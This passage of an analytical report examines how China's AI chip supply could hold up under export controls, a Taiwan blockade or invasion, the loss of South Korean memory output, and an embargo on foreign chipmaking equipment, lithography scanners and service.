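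The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Nvidia gave no reason for ending shipments in November. Licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of its revenue in the previous quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

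Black-market prices suggest that Chinese chips did not fill the gap. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Before the sales became legal, universities, data centre companies and bodies linked to the Chinese military had been seeking H200s through unofficial channels, according to Reuters findings from more than 100 tenders and academic papers, reported in Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

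### Beijing's own restrictions

China's government has also limited the supply of foreign chips. In November 2025, Reuters reported an order that data centres with any state funding use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips and cancel planned purchases, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The order could affect most Chinese data centres, since most have received some state support. The press also reported a ban on Nvidia chips in ByteDance's new data centres.

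Two broader measures were still drafts when the press reported them in 2026:

- **A national data centre network.** Beijing plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, and at least 80 per cent of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. State companies would run most of the sites. Spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent is not part of the plan.
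- **A ban on foreign foundries.** In July, the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was consulting companies on the proposal to keep Chinese designs out of foreign factories. SMIC would gain orders, but Chinese designers would lose access to better manufacturing, as Tom's Hardware's *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* points out.

Beijing's import restrictions both help and hurt China's ability to cope with a war. They lead developers to adopt chips that do not depend on Taiwan, and they give Chinese factories a reason to expand. But if Taiwanese and South Korean factories stopped in 2027, developers would not have the H200s that Beijing turned away in 2026, and China would probably have less computing power than it would have had without the restrictions. The benefit to Chinese chipmakers would matter more in a later war.

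If high-bandwidth memory (HBM) remains the limit on production, the proposed foundry ban would have little effect on total output in the meantime, because designs moved from TSMC to SMIC would need the same scarce memory.

For decades, Chinese officials urged companies to buy domestic chips, with disappointing results, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The think tank argues that the threat of losing foreign chips made companies more willing to buy Chinese ones, and cites a forecast that Chinese chips would make up half of the country's AI chip market in 2026.

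### Moving training to Ascend

DeepSeek tried to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips before it had to. After it released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to replace Nvidia's chips with Ascends, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Its attempt to train R2 on Ascends failed. Analysts blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and weaker software, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Huawei's engineers had more success getting Ascends to run finished models.

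Nvidia's links carry up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, while the standard link used with the 910C carries 64, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has since built a faster link, but it is less than half as fast as Nvidia's.

Huawei's own researchers had more success in the same year. They trained a model with 718 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The training used 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed. The team had simulated many model designs and chosen one that suited the hardware. This is harder for a developer whose software and model designs were built for Nvidia chips.

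Two claims of training on Ascends or other Chinese chips followed in June 2026. In one, the Shenzhen government said that a team including Huawei had used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). Post-training refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The government did not list DeepSeek among the participants.

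Meituan, a food delivery company, announced that it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan stated in the model's documentation, *LongCat-2.0*, that it had processed more than 35 trillion tokens without having to go back to an earlier saved version.

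A rough calculation suggests this is possible. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or about 10 trillion trillion in total. If the chips were as fast as the 910B and ran at 30 per cent of peak speed, 50,000 of them would finish in about three weeks. Outsiders can test the published model but cannot confirm which chips trained it.

NDTV Profit's *China's Meituan Trains 'Country's Largest' 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia Chips* reports that Meituan did not name the chipmaker but used Huawei's communication software. It also reports that the chips had much less memory than Nvidia's H800, and that memory was the "primary bottleneck". The H800 has 80 gigabytes and a whole Huawei 910C has 128, so the chips were more likely 910Bs, or 910Cs with each die counted separately.

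Outsiders who opened samples of both found TSMC dies. So although LongCat-2.0 is good evidence that Chinese developers can now write software for large training runs on Ascends, it may still have depended on Taiwanese factories.

DeepSeek may provide a better test of whether a leading Chinese developer can train on chips made mostly in China. In September 2026 it released programming tools for Ascends and described a system of 128 Ascend 950s that it had developed with Huawei (Business Standard, *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*, 2026). It now plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascends, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says the chips would be Ascend 950s, whose dies SMIC probably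 makes.

### Why a war would be different

After each cut-off, much of the replacement supply came from the same foreign factories. Nvidia could answer the 2022 and 2023 rules with new chips because TSMC could make them. Huawei could increase its output in 2025 because it had bought dies from TSMC. Smugglers and foreign cloud providers could divert part of a rapidly growing world supply.

The earlier cut-offs also left Chinese companies with other sources of computing power. When H20 sales stopped in 2025, they could still turn to Ascend chips, smuggled chips or foreign clouds, but the loss of Taiwan would affect all of these at once. The price of an H200 server tripled in a year when TSMC was working normally, so prices could rise much further in a war.

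Buyers also had time to prepare. The plan for the HBM controls leaked four months before they took effect, and cloud operators had 90 days to comply with the rule on remote access. A sudden conflict might give Chinese companies no warning. But if Beijing started the war, it would choose the date and could stockpile chips beforehand. Its import limits in 2025 and 2026 kept stocks lower, although it could lift those limits quickly while Nvidia was still willing to sell.

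The earlier cases may, in one respect, make China look less adaptable than it would be in a war. As long as developers could get Nvidia chips, they had little reason to spend months rewriting their software for Ascends. Without new Nvidia chips, they would have to, and the tools that DeepSeek and Huawei have published would help. In December 2026, DeepSeek also released the code it uses to run one of its models on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

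Huawei's engineers could become the bottleneck, however. Huawei has sent teams to help large customers such as Baidu, Tencent and iFLYTEK move their software to its chips, and in a war many more companies would need that help at once. Better software would also get more work out of each chip.

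## Scenario studies of war, blockade and seizure

None of the cut-offs of recent years stopped the factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so the evidence on a war that did stop them consists of war games, expert arguments, and statements by officials and companies. Blockade studies are the most solid because they start from real data on Taiwan's fuel stocks and electricity use. Claims about whether China could run a captured factory are mostly expert judgement and seldom include numbers.

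### Blockade and Taiwan's electricity

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 war games that CSIS ran on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In a war game, players make each side's decisions and fixed rules determine the losses, so the results combine modelling with judgement. Taiwan's gas ran out in most of the games, according to Taiwan News. When China blockaded at full strength, Taiwan needed American military help to keep receiving essential supplies.

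CSIS warned that Taiwan's electricity production could fall to 20 per cent of its normal level, according to an extract in Isegoria's *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity* (2025). All manufacturing would then stop, including chipmaking. This is probably a severe case, since CSIS raised it alongside Chinese attacks on the power grid. In a report covered by Fox News, the analysts Singleton and Montgomery thought an "energy quarantine" could halve power generation within weeks and force the government to choose between supplying hospitals and chipmakers.

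Both estimates reflect Taiwan's reliance on imported gas, which produced nearly 48 per cent of its electricity in 2025, according to Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan’s energy resilience*. In March 2026 Taiwan had about 11 days of gas in stock. TSMC uses almost 10 per cent of the island's electricity, and electronics manufacturing as a whole uses nearly a quarter. The table compares that normal use with the electricity that would be left.

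| Electricity still available | Share TSMC would need | Share all electronics makers would need |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (normal) | 10% | 25% |
| 50% (Singleton and Montgomery) | 20% | 50% |
| 20% (CSIS) | 50% | More than the total |

Taiwan could still run TSMC at full output on half its usual electricity if it cut much of its other use, but on a fifth it could hardly do so and keep hospitals and water pumps running. Miller writes in *Usines de puces électroniques* that TSMC used its backup generators during voltage dips in the 2021 outages. The generators need fuel too, so they probably could not replace the grid for weeks on end.

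China could also make the blockade selective. *Annexation of Taiwan* (2024), by Andrew Erickson and Gabriel Collins, describes a "porous" blockade that stops weapons but lets through food, fuel, chipmaking materials and finished chips. Chinese developers might then lose little computing power, unless Washington responded with its own restrictions. The scenario reflects Erickson and Collins's judgement about Chinese strategy, not the results of a war game.

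### The Hormuz disruption of 2026

The American and Israeli war against Iran partly tested Taiwan's energy supply in 2026. It closed the Strait of Hormuz to most commercial shipping, including the tankers from Qatar that carried about a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas. The Insider reported that Qatar then declared force majeure, a legal release from its delivery contracts. TSMC said at the time that it expected no significant near-term effect on production.

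Arab 48's *كيف تجنّبت صناعة الرقائق في تايوان أخطر أزمة اقتصاديّة في تاريخها؟* (2026) reported in late July that Taiwan got through the crisis without a power cut. Taiwan bought gas from other suppliers at about twice the pre-war price, and in April the United States became its largest gas supplier. It could afford this because it held almost $600 billion in foreign currency reserves.

The threat remained on 27 July, when the government brought forward its winter fuel planning because the conflict had spread to the Red Sea (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). A month earlier, Taiwan's state oil and gas company had hoped to receive Qatari LNG deliveries from early September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*).

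The outcome is a poor guide to a blockade, because Taiwan can switch to another supplier only if ships can still reach it. In a blockade, the size of the stock would matter much more. If Taiwan cut its gas use by half, 11 days of gas would last about three weeks. The government plans to expand storage to 24 days by 2027, which would last nearly seven weeks at the same rate. Coal, which supplies about 39 per cent of the electricity, also comes by sea. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* notes that China could also bombard the stockpiles.

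Helium may be harder to replace than natural gas. Chipmakers use it to cool wafers and tools, and Qatar produces about a third of the world's supply. Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88 per cent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Taiwanese companies expected to find helium in the United States and Australia, but Miller warned that a factory needs months to approve a new supplier.

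A helium shortage would probably affect AI chips last. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics expected chipmakers to favour profitable AI chips over other products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week*. If they do, a moderate shortage would affect Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips later than phone makers.

South Korea's memory plants faced less risk from the same disruption. The country had about a month of gas in stock in July, compared with Taiwan's 12 days, and Hsiao described Taiwan's chipmakers as the major helium buyers most exposed to Qatar. But the Korean plants use helium too, so a long closure could reduce memory and logic output at the same time without a war in East Asia.

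### Destroying the factories

Fighting could damage Taiwan's factories by accident, but some American writers have proposed destroying them on purpose. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) wanted Taiwan to threaten to demolish TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that China would expect to lose chips by conquering Taiwan instead of gaining a chip industry. To make the threat believable, they suggested triggering the demolition automatically once an invasion was confirmed and planning to evacuate the engineers.

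McKinney and Harris also proposed two measures that would affect Chinese AI developers more directly. Taiwan would prepare missile strikes on chip factories in mainland China, including SMIC's plant in Shanghai, and the United States, South Korea and other allies would plan an embargo on chip sales to China. If Taiwan hit SMIC's advanced lines, Chinese developers would lose what would otherwise be their main wartime source of new logic dies. Later debate has paid much more attention to TSMC than to SMIC.

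Broken Nest is an argument about deterrence and does not model the effects on chip supply. It has had influential supporters. Elbridge Colby, then the nominee for a senior Pentagon post, had said that destroying TSMC would be imperative if China tried to capture it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*.

David Sacks argued in CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that the prospect of losing TSMC would not stop an invasion, because Beijing wanted Taiwan long before it had a chip industry. He also warned that threatening to destroy the company helps Chinese propaganda. His main practical point was that the United States could disable the factories without destroying them, by withholding equipment and service.

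Taiwan might also need the chips itself, since its forces would use them to make missiles during a war, as The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason expected Taiwan's government to wait and see how the war went rather than destroy its most important industry at the start. They considered quiet sabotage of key equipment more plausible than demolition.

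Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's plants. In October 2022 the head of the National Security Bureau, Chen Ming-tong, said there was no need to blow up TSMC, because China could not run it. In May 2023 the defence minister said Taiwan would not let the United States destroy the plants. These statements are weak evidence about what would happen in a war, because a government would have good reasons to deny a demolition plan even if it had one, and it might change its mind as Chinese troops approached the factories.

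McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replied that statements like Chen's were almost invitations to take TSMC. Michèle Flournoy, a former American defence official, had warned that destroying TSMC would do $2 trillion of damage to the world economy in the first year. McKinney answered that the invasion would already have caused enormous damage, and that keeping the factories intact would make sense only if the world planned to buy chips from an occupied Taiwan.

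Replacing the factories would take years, whoever destroyed them. In *Annexation of Taiwan*, Collins and Erickson estimated that building production lines elsewhere under an emergency programme would take at least two to three years, and more realistically five. Nvidia's output would therefore stay low for most of that time.

### What a captured factory would need

Even if the factory buildings survived, China would still need working machines, people who could run them, and a steady supply of foreign parts and chemicals. The best-known obstacle is a remote switch on the most advanced machines. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable them if China invaded, according to South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could do this, and the Netherlands had simulated an invasion, according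 to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*.

Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and no outsider has seen the mechanism work. McKinney pointed out that China could block the command by cutting the 15 undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet, or by jamming its satellite links. Machines that shut down unless ASML regularly renewed their permission to run would avoid this problem, but the reports do not describe such a system.

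Despite its title, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* describes a switch that would shut off TSMC's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines but leave them physically intact. No comparable switch has been reported for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that chipmakers also use.

Losing foreign supplies would probably matter more than the switch. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would make the company's factories "non-operable" because they depend on a constant connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said in *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions* (Hunter, 2023) that keeping the factories running without imported parts, gases, chemicals and maintenance would be extraordinarily difficult. Liu had an interest in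 saying this, since it gave Beijing less reason to attack, but Miller and Sacks reached the same conclusion independently of TSMC.

The factories would also need engineers. Yadav and Reason thought the most advanced machines might not run well for even a day without someone to manage them. But they thought the engineers were unlikely to be evacuated, because the organisers would have to identify the staff China could not replace and move them during an attack. Time could also be short. A Chinese analyst told McKinney and Harris that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours. Engineers who stayed behind could still damage the equipment or refuse to work.

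### Whether older production lines could run

The argument that China could use a captured factory is strongest for the older production lines. McKinney argued that Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough way to run the machines, as they had with DUV equipment. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines, and TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used them too. On those lines, Chinese engineers would be taking over a kind of production they already understood, with no EUV machines to restart.

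Such lines could make a lot of AI chips. Suppose China got 10,000 wafers a month from captured 7-nanometre lines, with dies the size of those in the Ascend 950. TSMC's earlier dies for Huawei probably had a yield of about 70 per cent, which at the same defect rate would mean about 80 per cent for these smaller dies:

1. Each wafer has room for about 140 dies, of which about 115 would work.
2. With two dies per chip and a 20 per cent loss in packaging, each wafer would provide about 46 chips.
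3. In a year, 120,000 wafers would provide about 5.5 million chips, or 2.8 million H100e.

That is about three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It is an upper estimate, because Huawei designed the 950 for SMIC's newer N+3 process, and the same circuit would probably need a larger die on an older process.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would prevent China from using most of Taiwan's captured logic capacity for its better accelerators. Huawei could most easily restart production of the 910C's dies, because it designed them for TSMC's process. But the dies from 10,000 wafers a month would need about 28 million stacks of HBM a year, and Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese factories would make about 1.6 million in 2026. The 950PR can use ordinary Chinese memory, but Huawei would first have to adapt its dies to TSMC's process, which could take a year or more.

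Defense Priorities, an American think tank, rejects even the modest version of this argument. It calls the factories a "hollow prize" because the United States and its allies could cut off supplies for which China has no substitute. SMIC's success with DUV machines does not fully answer this objection, because SMIC could buy foreign machines, parts and chemicals while it was learning. Under an embargo, captured production lines would compete with SMIC for whatever Chinese suppliers could make.

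The two sides disagree mainly because Liu and Chris Miller were describing what would happen soon after supplies stopped, while McKinney was thinking of the longer run. Neither side has estimated how long a restart would take. The captured lines would probably add little to China's computing power in the first year or two. After that, a partial recovery is plausible for the older lines but much less so for EUV lines. China might benefit sooner by taking the captured DUV machines apart for spare parts for SMIC's own machines.

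### Control without an invasion

China would avoid most of these problems if it gained control of TSMC while the suppliers and staff stayed in place. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, imagined how this could happen:

1. In May 2027, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan and makes ships and aircraft stop for inspection on the mainland first.
2. Insurers and shipping companies stay away, but Beijing promises TSMC's customers and suppliers that their goods can pass.
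3. Taiwan runs short of food and fuel, and the White House does not send warships through the exercise zones.
4. In August, Chinese state investors offer to buy 51 per cent of TSMC, whose market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island if Taiwan accepts.

The stake would cost about $153 billion at that price. *Annexation of Taiwan* suggests that foreign suppliers might keep serving the company, because their governments would fear the economic damage of stopping the world's most important chip factories. The paper adds that Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent could then get the advanced chips that export controls now deny them. This is the most favourable scenario for Chinese AI developers, since the factories would have power, parts, engineers and EUV machines.

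Collins and Erickson invented the scenario to examine a danger they call a low-probability contingency. It requires Taiwan to give in, Washington to hold back and suppliers to cooperate within the same few months. They also describe several ways to stop the sale. Taiwan's government could give itself a veto over any controlling stake. American investors held 41 per cent of the TSMC shares traded in Taiwan at the time, and American courts could try to freeze sales made under military pressure.

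Even a successful takeover would leave China short of HBM if South Korea kept to the American ban on selling it to China. Collins and Erickson expected Beijing to use its control of chip supplies to divide the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. South Korea's choice would be especially important for AI accelerators, which need HBM.

### How South Korea's output could be lost

Most studies of a war over Taiwan leave South Korea's factories out. Cancian describes the risks to China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States. Collins and Erickson treat South Korea mainly as an ally that could waver, and McKinney and Harris mention it as a rival chipmaker and a partner in an embargo. None of them estimates how likely South Korea is to lose its memory production, so the possible causes are a matter of reasoning:

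- **A wider war.** American forces have bases in South Korea, and China might attack them if they joined the defence of Taiwan. Collins and Erickson also argue that control of Taiwan would let China dominate the main sea approaches to South Korea. Its factories could then lose energy and materials even if no missile hit them.
- **A Korean war.** North Korea might attack while American forces were busy around Taiwan, or for reasons of its own. The main Samsung and SK Hynix plants are within range of its missiles. This could destroy memory production while Taiwan's factories kept working.
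- **Disrupted shipping.** Fighting near Taiwan would force some ships to take longer routes to South Korea and raise their insurance costs. It would probably not stop the memory plants by itself, because most ships could go around, and HBM is light enough to leave by air.
- **A refusal to sell.** Seoul could join an embargo on China without any damage to its factories. This could take effect within days, and a settlement could reverse it almost as quickly.

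A refusal to sell is the most likely of the four in a war that stayed around Taiwan, because it would not require an attack on South Korea. American rules have barred direct sales of HBM to Chinese developers since the end of 2024, so a refusal would reduce their supply less than it might seem. The larger loss would be of ordinary memory and storage chips, which every AI server also needs. Stricter checks on distributors could also reduce HBM smuggling.

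South Korea would have reasons to hesitate before cutting off chip sales to China. China is a large market for its chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix both own factories there that Beijing could seize in response. The destruction of Korean plants would also deprive Nvidia of memory and reduce the supply of accelerators to Chinese companies' foreign data centres, whereas a Korean refusal to sell to China would not.

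### Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes conventional DRAM in Wuxi. SK Hynix also owns a memory plant in China that it bought from Intel. None of these factories makes HBM, so Chinese companies could not use them to replace the missing supply directly.

In August 2025 the American government announced that the companies would need licences to install American chipmaking equipment in their plants in China, according to SiliconANGLE's *US makes it harder for chipmakers to run fabs in China* (2025). Officials planned to let the companies keep running existing lines but not upgrade them or add capacity. If that policy held, any plants China took over would be ageing and would still need American parts and service.

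Beijing could order the Korean-owned plants in China to keep selling to Chinese customers, or put Chinese managers in charge. Korean engineers might leave, and the parent companies could withhold software and technical help. But China would have a better chance of keeping these plants running than TSMC's, because they already employ local staff, work with Chinese suppliers and do not depend on sea or air links to Taiwan.

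Their main value to AI developers would be indirect. If the Wuxi plant kept supplying memory for phones, computers and servers, CXMT could assign more of its own wafers to HBM. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, so each additional 10,000 would add a third of that amount. Spare wafers alone would not remove the shortage, because CXMT would still need the equipment to turn them into working stacks.

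## What Chinese chip factories still import

SMIC, CXMT and Huawei's own plants make their chips mostly on foreign machines, with foreign parts and chemicals. Estimates of what China could produce alone assume that these factories would keep running as they do now. An equipment embargo could disrupt their production even if nobody attacked the mainland.

Five companies sell most of the world's chipmaking equipment: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Chinese customers paid them $38 billion in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP based on the companies' figures. That was 39 per cent of the five companies' combined revenue.

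### How much of the equipment is Chinese

Estimates of the Chinese-made share of new equipment in 2025 range from 21 to 35 per cent. CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* cites the broker Bernstein's estimate of 21 per cent. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2 per cent, up from 8 per cent in 2021. Van Gerven (2026) reports the China Semiconductor Industry Association's figure of 35 per cent in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*. A little over 20 per cent is the safer figure, because the two outside estimates nearly agree and the association represents the industry it is measuring.

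These shares describe new purchases, but factories also use machines they bought years ago. If the Chinese share rose evenly from 8 to 23 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and spending was similar each year, foreign companies supplied about 85 per cent of what Chinese factories bought in that period.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese share of purchases, 2025 | Known stock |
|---|---|---|---|
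| Lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon, Japan | Practically none for immersion scanners | About 343 immersion scanners |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | 31% (Bernstein); over 40% (industry association) | Over 8,800 chambers from the Chinese firm AMEC, worldwide, including other tool types |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | 27% (Bernstein); over 40% (industry association) | Unknown |
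| Inspection | KLA, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | No figure, but low for advanced tools | Unknown |
| Photoresist | Japanese chemical companies | Very small for advanced resist | Unknown |

The Chinese machines are also concentrated in factories that make older chips. CSIS thinks this probably explains most of the gains in etching and deposition. According to TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026), leading Chinese toolmakers have early machines for 7-nanometre production but lack the close feedback from chip factories needed to improve them. Beijing reportedly now approves factory expansions only if at least half of the new equipment is Chinese, which should give toolmakers more of that feedback.

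### Lithography

Lithography machines are the hardest imports for Chinese toolmakers to replace. These machines, called scanners, project the circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners to China, so SMIC makes its best chips on immersion scanners, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water.

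Chinese-owned chipmakers bought 343 of these scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank cited in Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. About 270 are of a model accurate enough for 7-nanometre chips. The chipmakers bought about 90 scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, more than two thirds of ASML's immersion scanner sales in those years. Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible but could not reproduce the yearly figures from ASML's accounts, and it is unclear how many of the scanners still work.

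Figures from Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, allow a rough estimate of how many scanners AI chips need:

1. A 7-nanometre wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Without EUV, the factory has to repeat the exposure for a dozen or so critical layers two to four times, which brings the total to about 100 exposures.
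2. A scanner can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. Suppose it manages half of that, or 1.2 million.
3. One scanner can then handle 12,000 wafers a year, or 1,000 a month.
4. SMIC's forecast advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 would need about 60 scanners.

This is less than a fifth of the 343, and probably an overestimate, because older machines can print some of the layers. Huawei's Ascend chips alone would need about a dozen scanners at the roughly 11,000 wafers a month estimated earlier for 2026. China could therefore lose a large part of its scanners and still make AI chips, if the government moved machines and parts from less important factories. CXMT would need some of the same scanners to make memory chips.

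A ban on new scanners would mainly limit growth. Nick Brown of CTS estimates in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that China's existing scanners could support AI chip production equal to only about a tenth of America's through 2035, even if China used them all for AI chips and replaced its foreign etching and deposition machines. CXMT was still importing heavily in 2026. Equipment imports into its home province, Anhui, reached $226 million in March, and 57 per cent of that was for lithography, according to Bank of America figures cited by CNA. That would pay for about two immersion scanners at the $60 million to $80 million each that Brown gives as the price.

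Chinese scanners may eventually replace ASML's. The Information reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai would make about five immersion scanners that year and around 20 in 2027, with SMIC, CXMT and the chipmaker Hua Hong among the first customers. Even 20 would be less than a quarter of the number Chinese companies were importing each year. William Beavington, an analyst at Jefferies, pointed out that earlier reports of such progress had proved false.

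The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to make these machines in large numbers in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), while Brown does not expect enough good machines until some way into the 2030s. One reason for caution is that Chinese toolmakers have no lens supplier equivalent to Zeiss, the German company that provides all of ASML's optics. ASML says it could not stay in business without those optics.

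### Etching, deposition and inspection

Etching machines cut the printed pattern into the wafer, and deposition machines add thin films of new material. Chinese companies are much stronger in both of these. AMEC, one of the largest, had more than 8,800 process chambers running on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). SMIC also needs more of these machines than TSMC does for a similar chip, because its extra exposures usually require extra etching and deposition.

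To make HBM, CXMT also has to etch thousands of tiny vertical holes through each memory die to connect the layers of a stack. In 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT could still buy the best machines for this from Japanese suppliers. They considered the restricted stacking machines less important because older ones can do the work, though more slowly.

Chinese suppliers are weaker in inspection machines, which look for defects and measure whether each layer is in the right place. They still lag in the high-end versions, according to Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026). A factory can run without good inspection for a while, but it may discover a faulty machine only after hundreds more wafers have passed through it.

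A rise in defects reduces the yield of large dies the most. A common approximation for the share of dies that work is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. SemiAnalysis has put SMIC's 7-nanometre defect density at about 0.14 per square centimetre, around double that of two of TSMC's newer processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The table shows what would happen if SMIC's defect density doubled.

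| Die | Area | Working dies at 0.14 | Working dies at 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 mm² | 83% | 68% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 57% | 33% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 39% | 16% |

Starting yields are uncertain. The earlier estimate for the 950, based on Epoch AI's assumption, was 35 per cent. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders put yields for advanced chips made on older scanners at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80.

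### Photoresist, parts and service

Photoresist comes mostly from Japan, according to *Lithography War* (2026) by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who has worked in lithography for 30 years. A factory uses it for every exposure, and it degrades in storage, so nobody can stockpile many years' supply.

Chinese companies made very little of the advanced kind of resist until recently. Jiangsu Nata, one of the first to develop resist for this type of scanner, sold just over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) of it in 2024, according to the state newspaper China Daily. Assuming the resist for one exposure costs $1, those sales would cover about 1,200 advanced wafers a month, less than 3 per cent of SMIC's capacity a year later. Output has probably grown since, and China Daily cites sources at SMIC and Hua Hong who see significant progress. But a factory has to test a new resist and adjust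 its process before using it.

Immersion scanners also need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site in China, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. If service dates are spread evenly, half of the scanners would miss a service in the first three months of an embargo, and all of them within six. ASML's service revenue at risk in China is usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That would be $3 million to $4 million a year for each immersion scanner if it all came from those machines.

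A scanner that missed a service would probably lose accuracy before it stopped working. This would affect SMIC's advanced chips first, because making them depends on lining up repeated exposures to within a few nanometres. The same scanner might print older types of chip well enough for years. Its lifespan would then depend on the parts that wear out or fail. Some of these are hard to copy, such as the Zeiss lenses and the light sources from Cymer, ASML's supplier in California.

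### What earlier withdrawals showed

In October 2022, new American rules barred US citizens and companies from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and American toolmakers withdrew service staff. China's chip output fell by 9.8 per cent that year, according to CSIS, but the rules probably do not explain the whole fall. They applied for less than three months of 2022, so output in the last quarter would have had to drop by nearly 40 per cent if they were the only cause. Demand for phones and computers was also weak that year.

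SMIC's later progress is better evidence, because the company introduced the denser process that Huawei uses for the Ascend 950 after losing much of its American support in 2022. However, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, so SMIC has faced only a partial embargo.

A wider cut-off came close in 2024, when the Dutch government considered banning ASML from servicing its machines in China. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that the most advanced scanners might stop working within a year, but servicing continued, so the warning was never tested. Japan's 2019 controls on photoresist and two other chemicals sold to South Korea are also weak evidence of what a cut-off would do, because Japan kept granting licences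 and South Korean factories kept running.

### Months or years

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban sales of immersion scanners to China and stop companies from servicing those already there. The bill has started an argument about how long Chinese factories could last without foreign service. By early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to attach the act to the annual defence bill.

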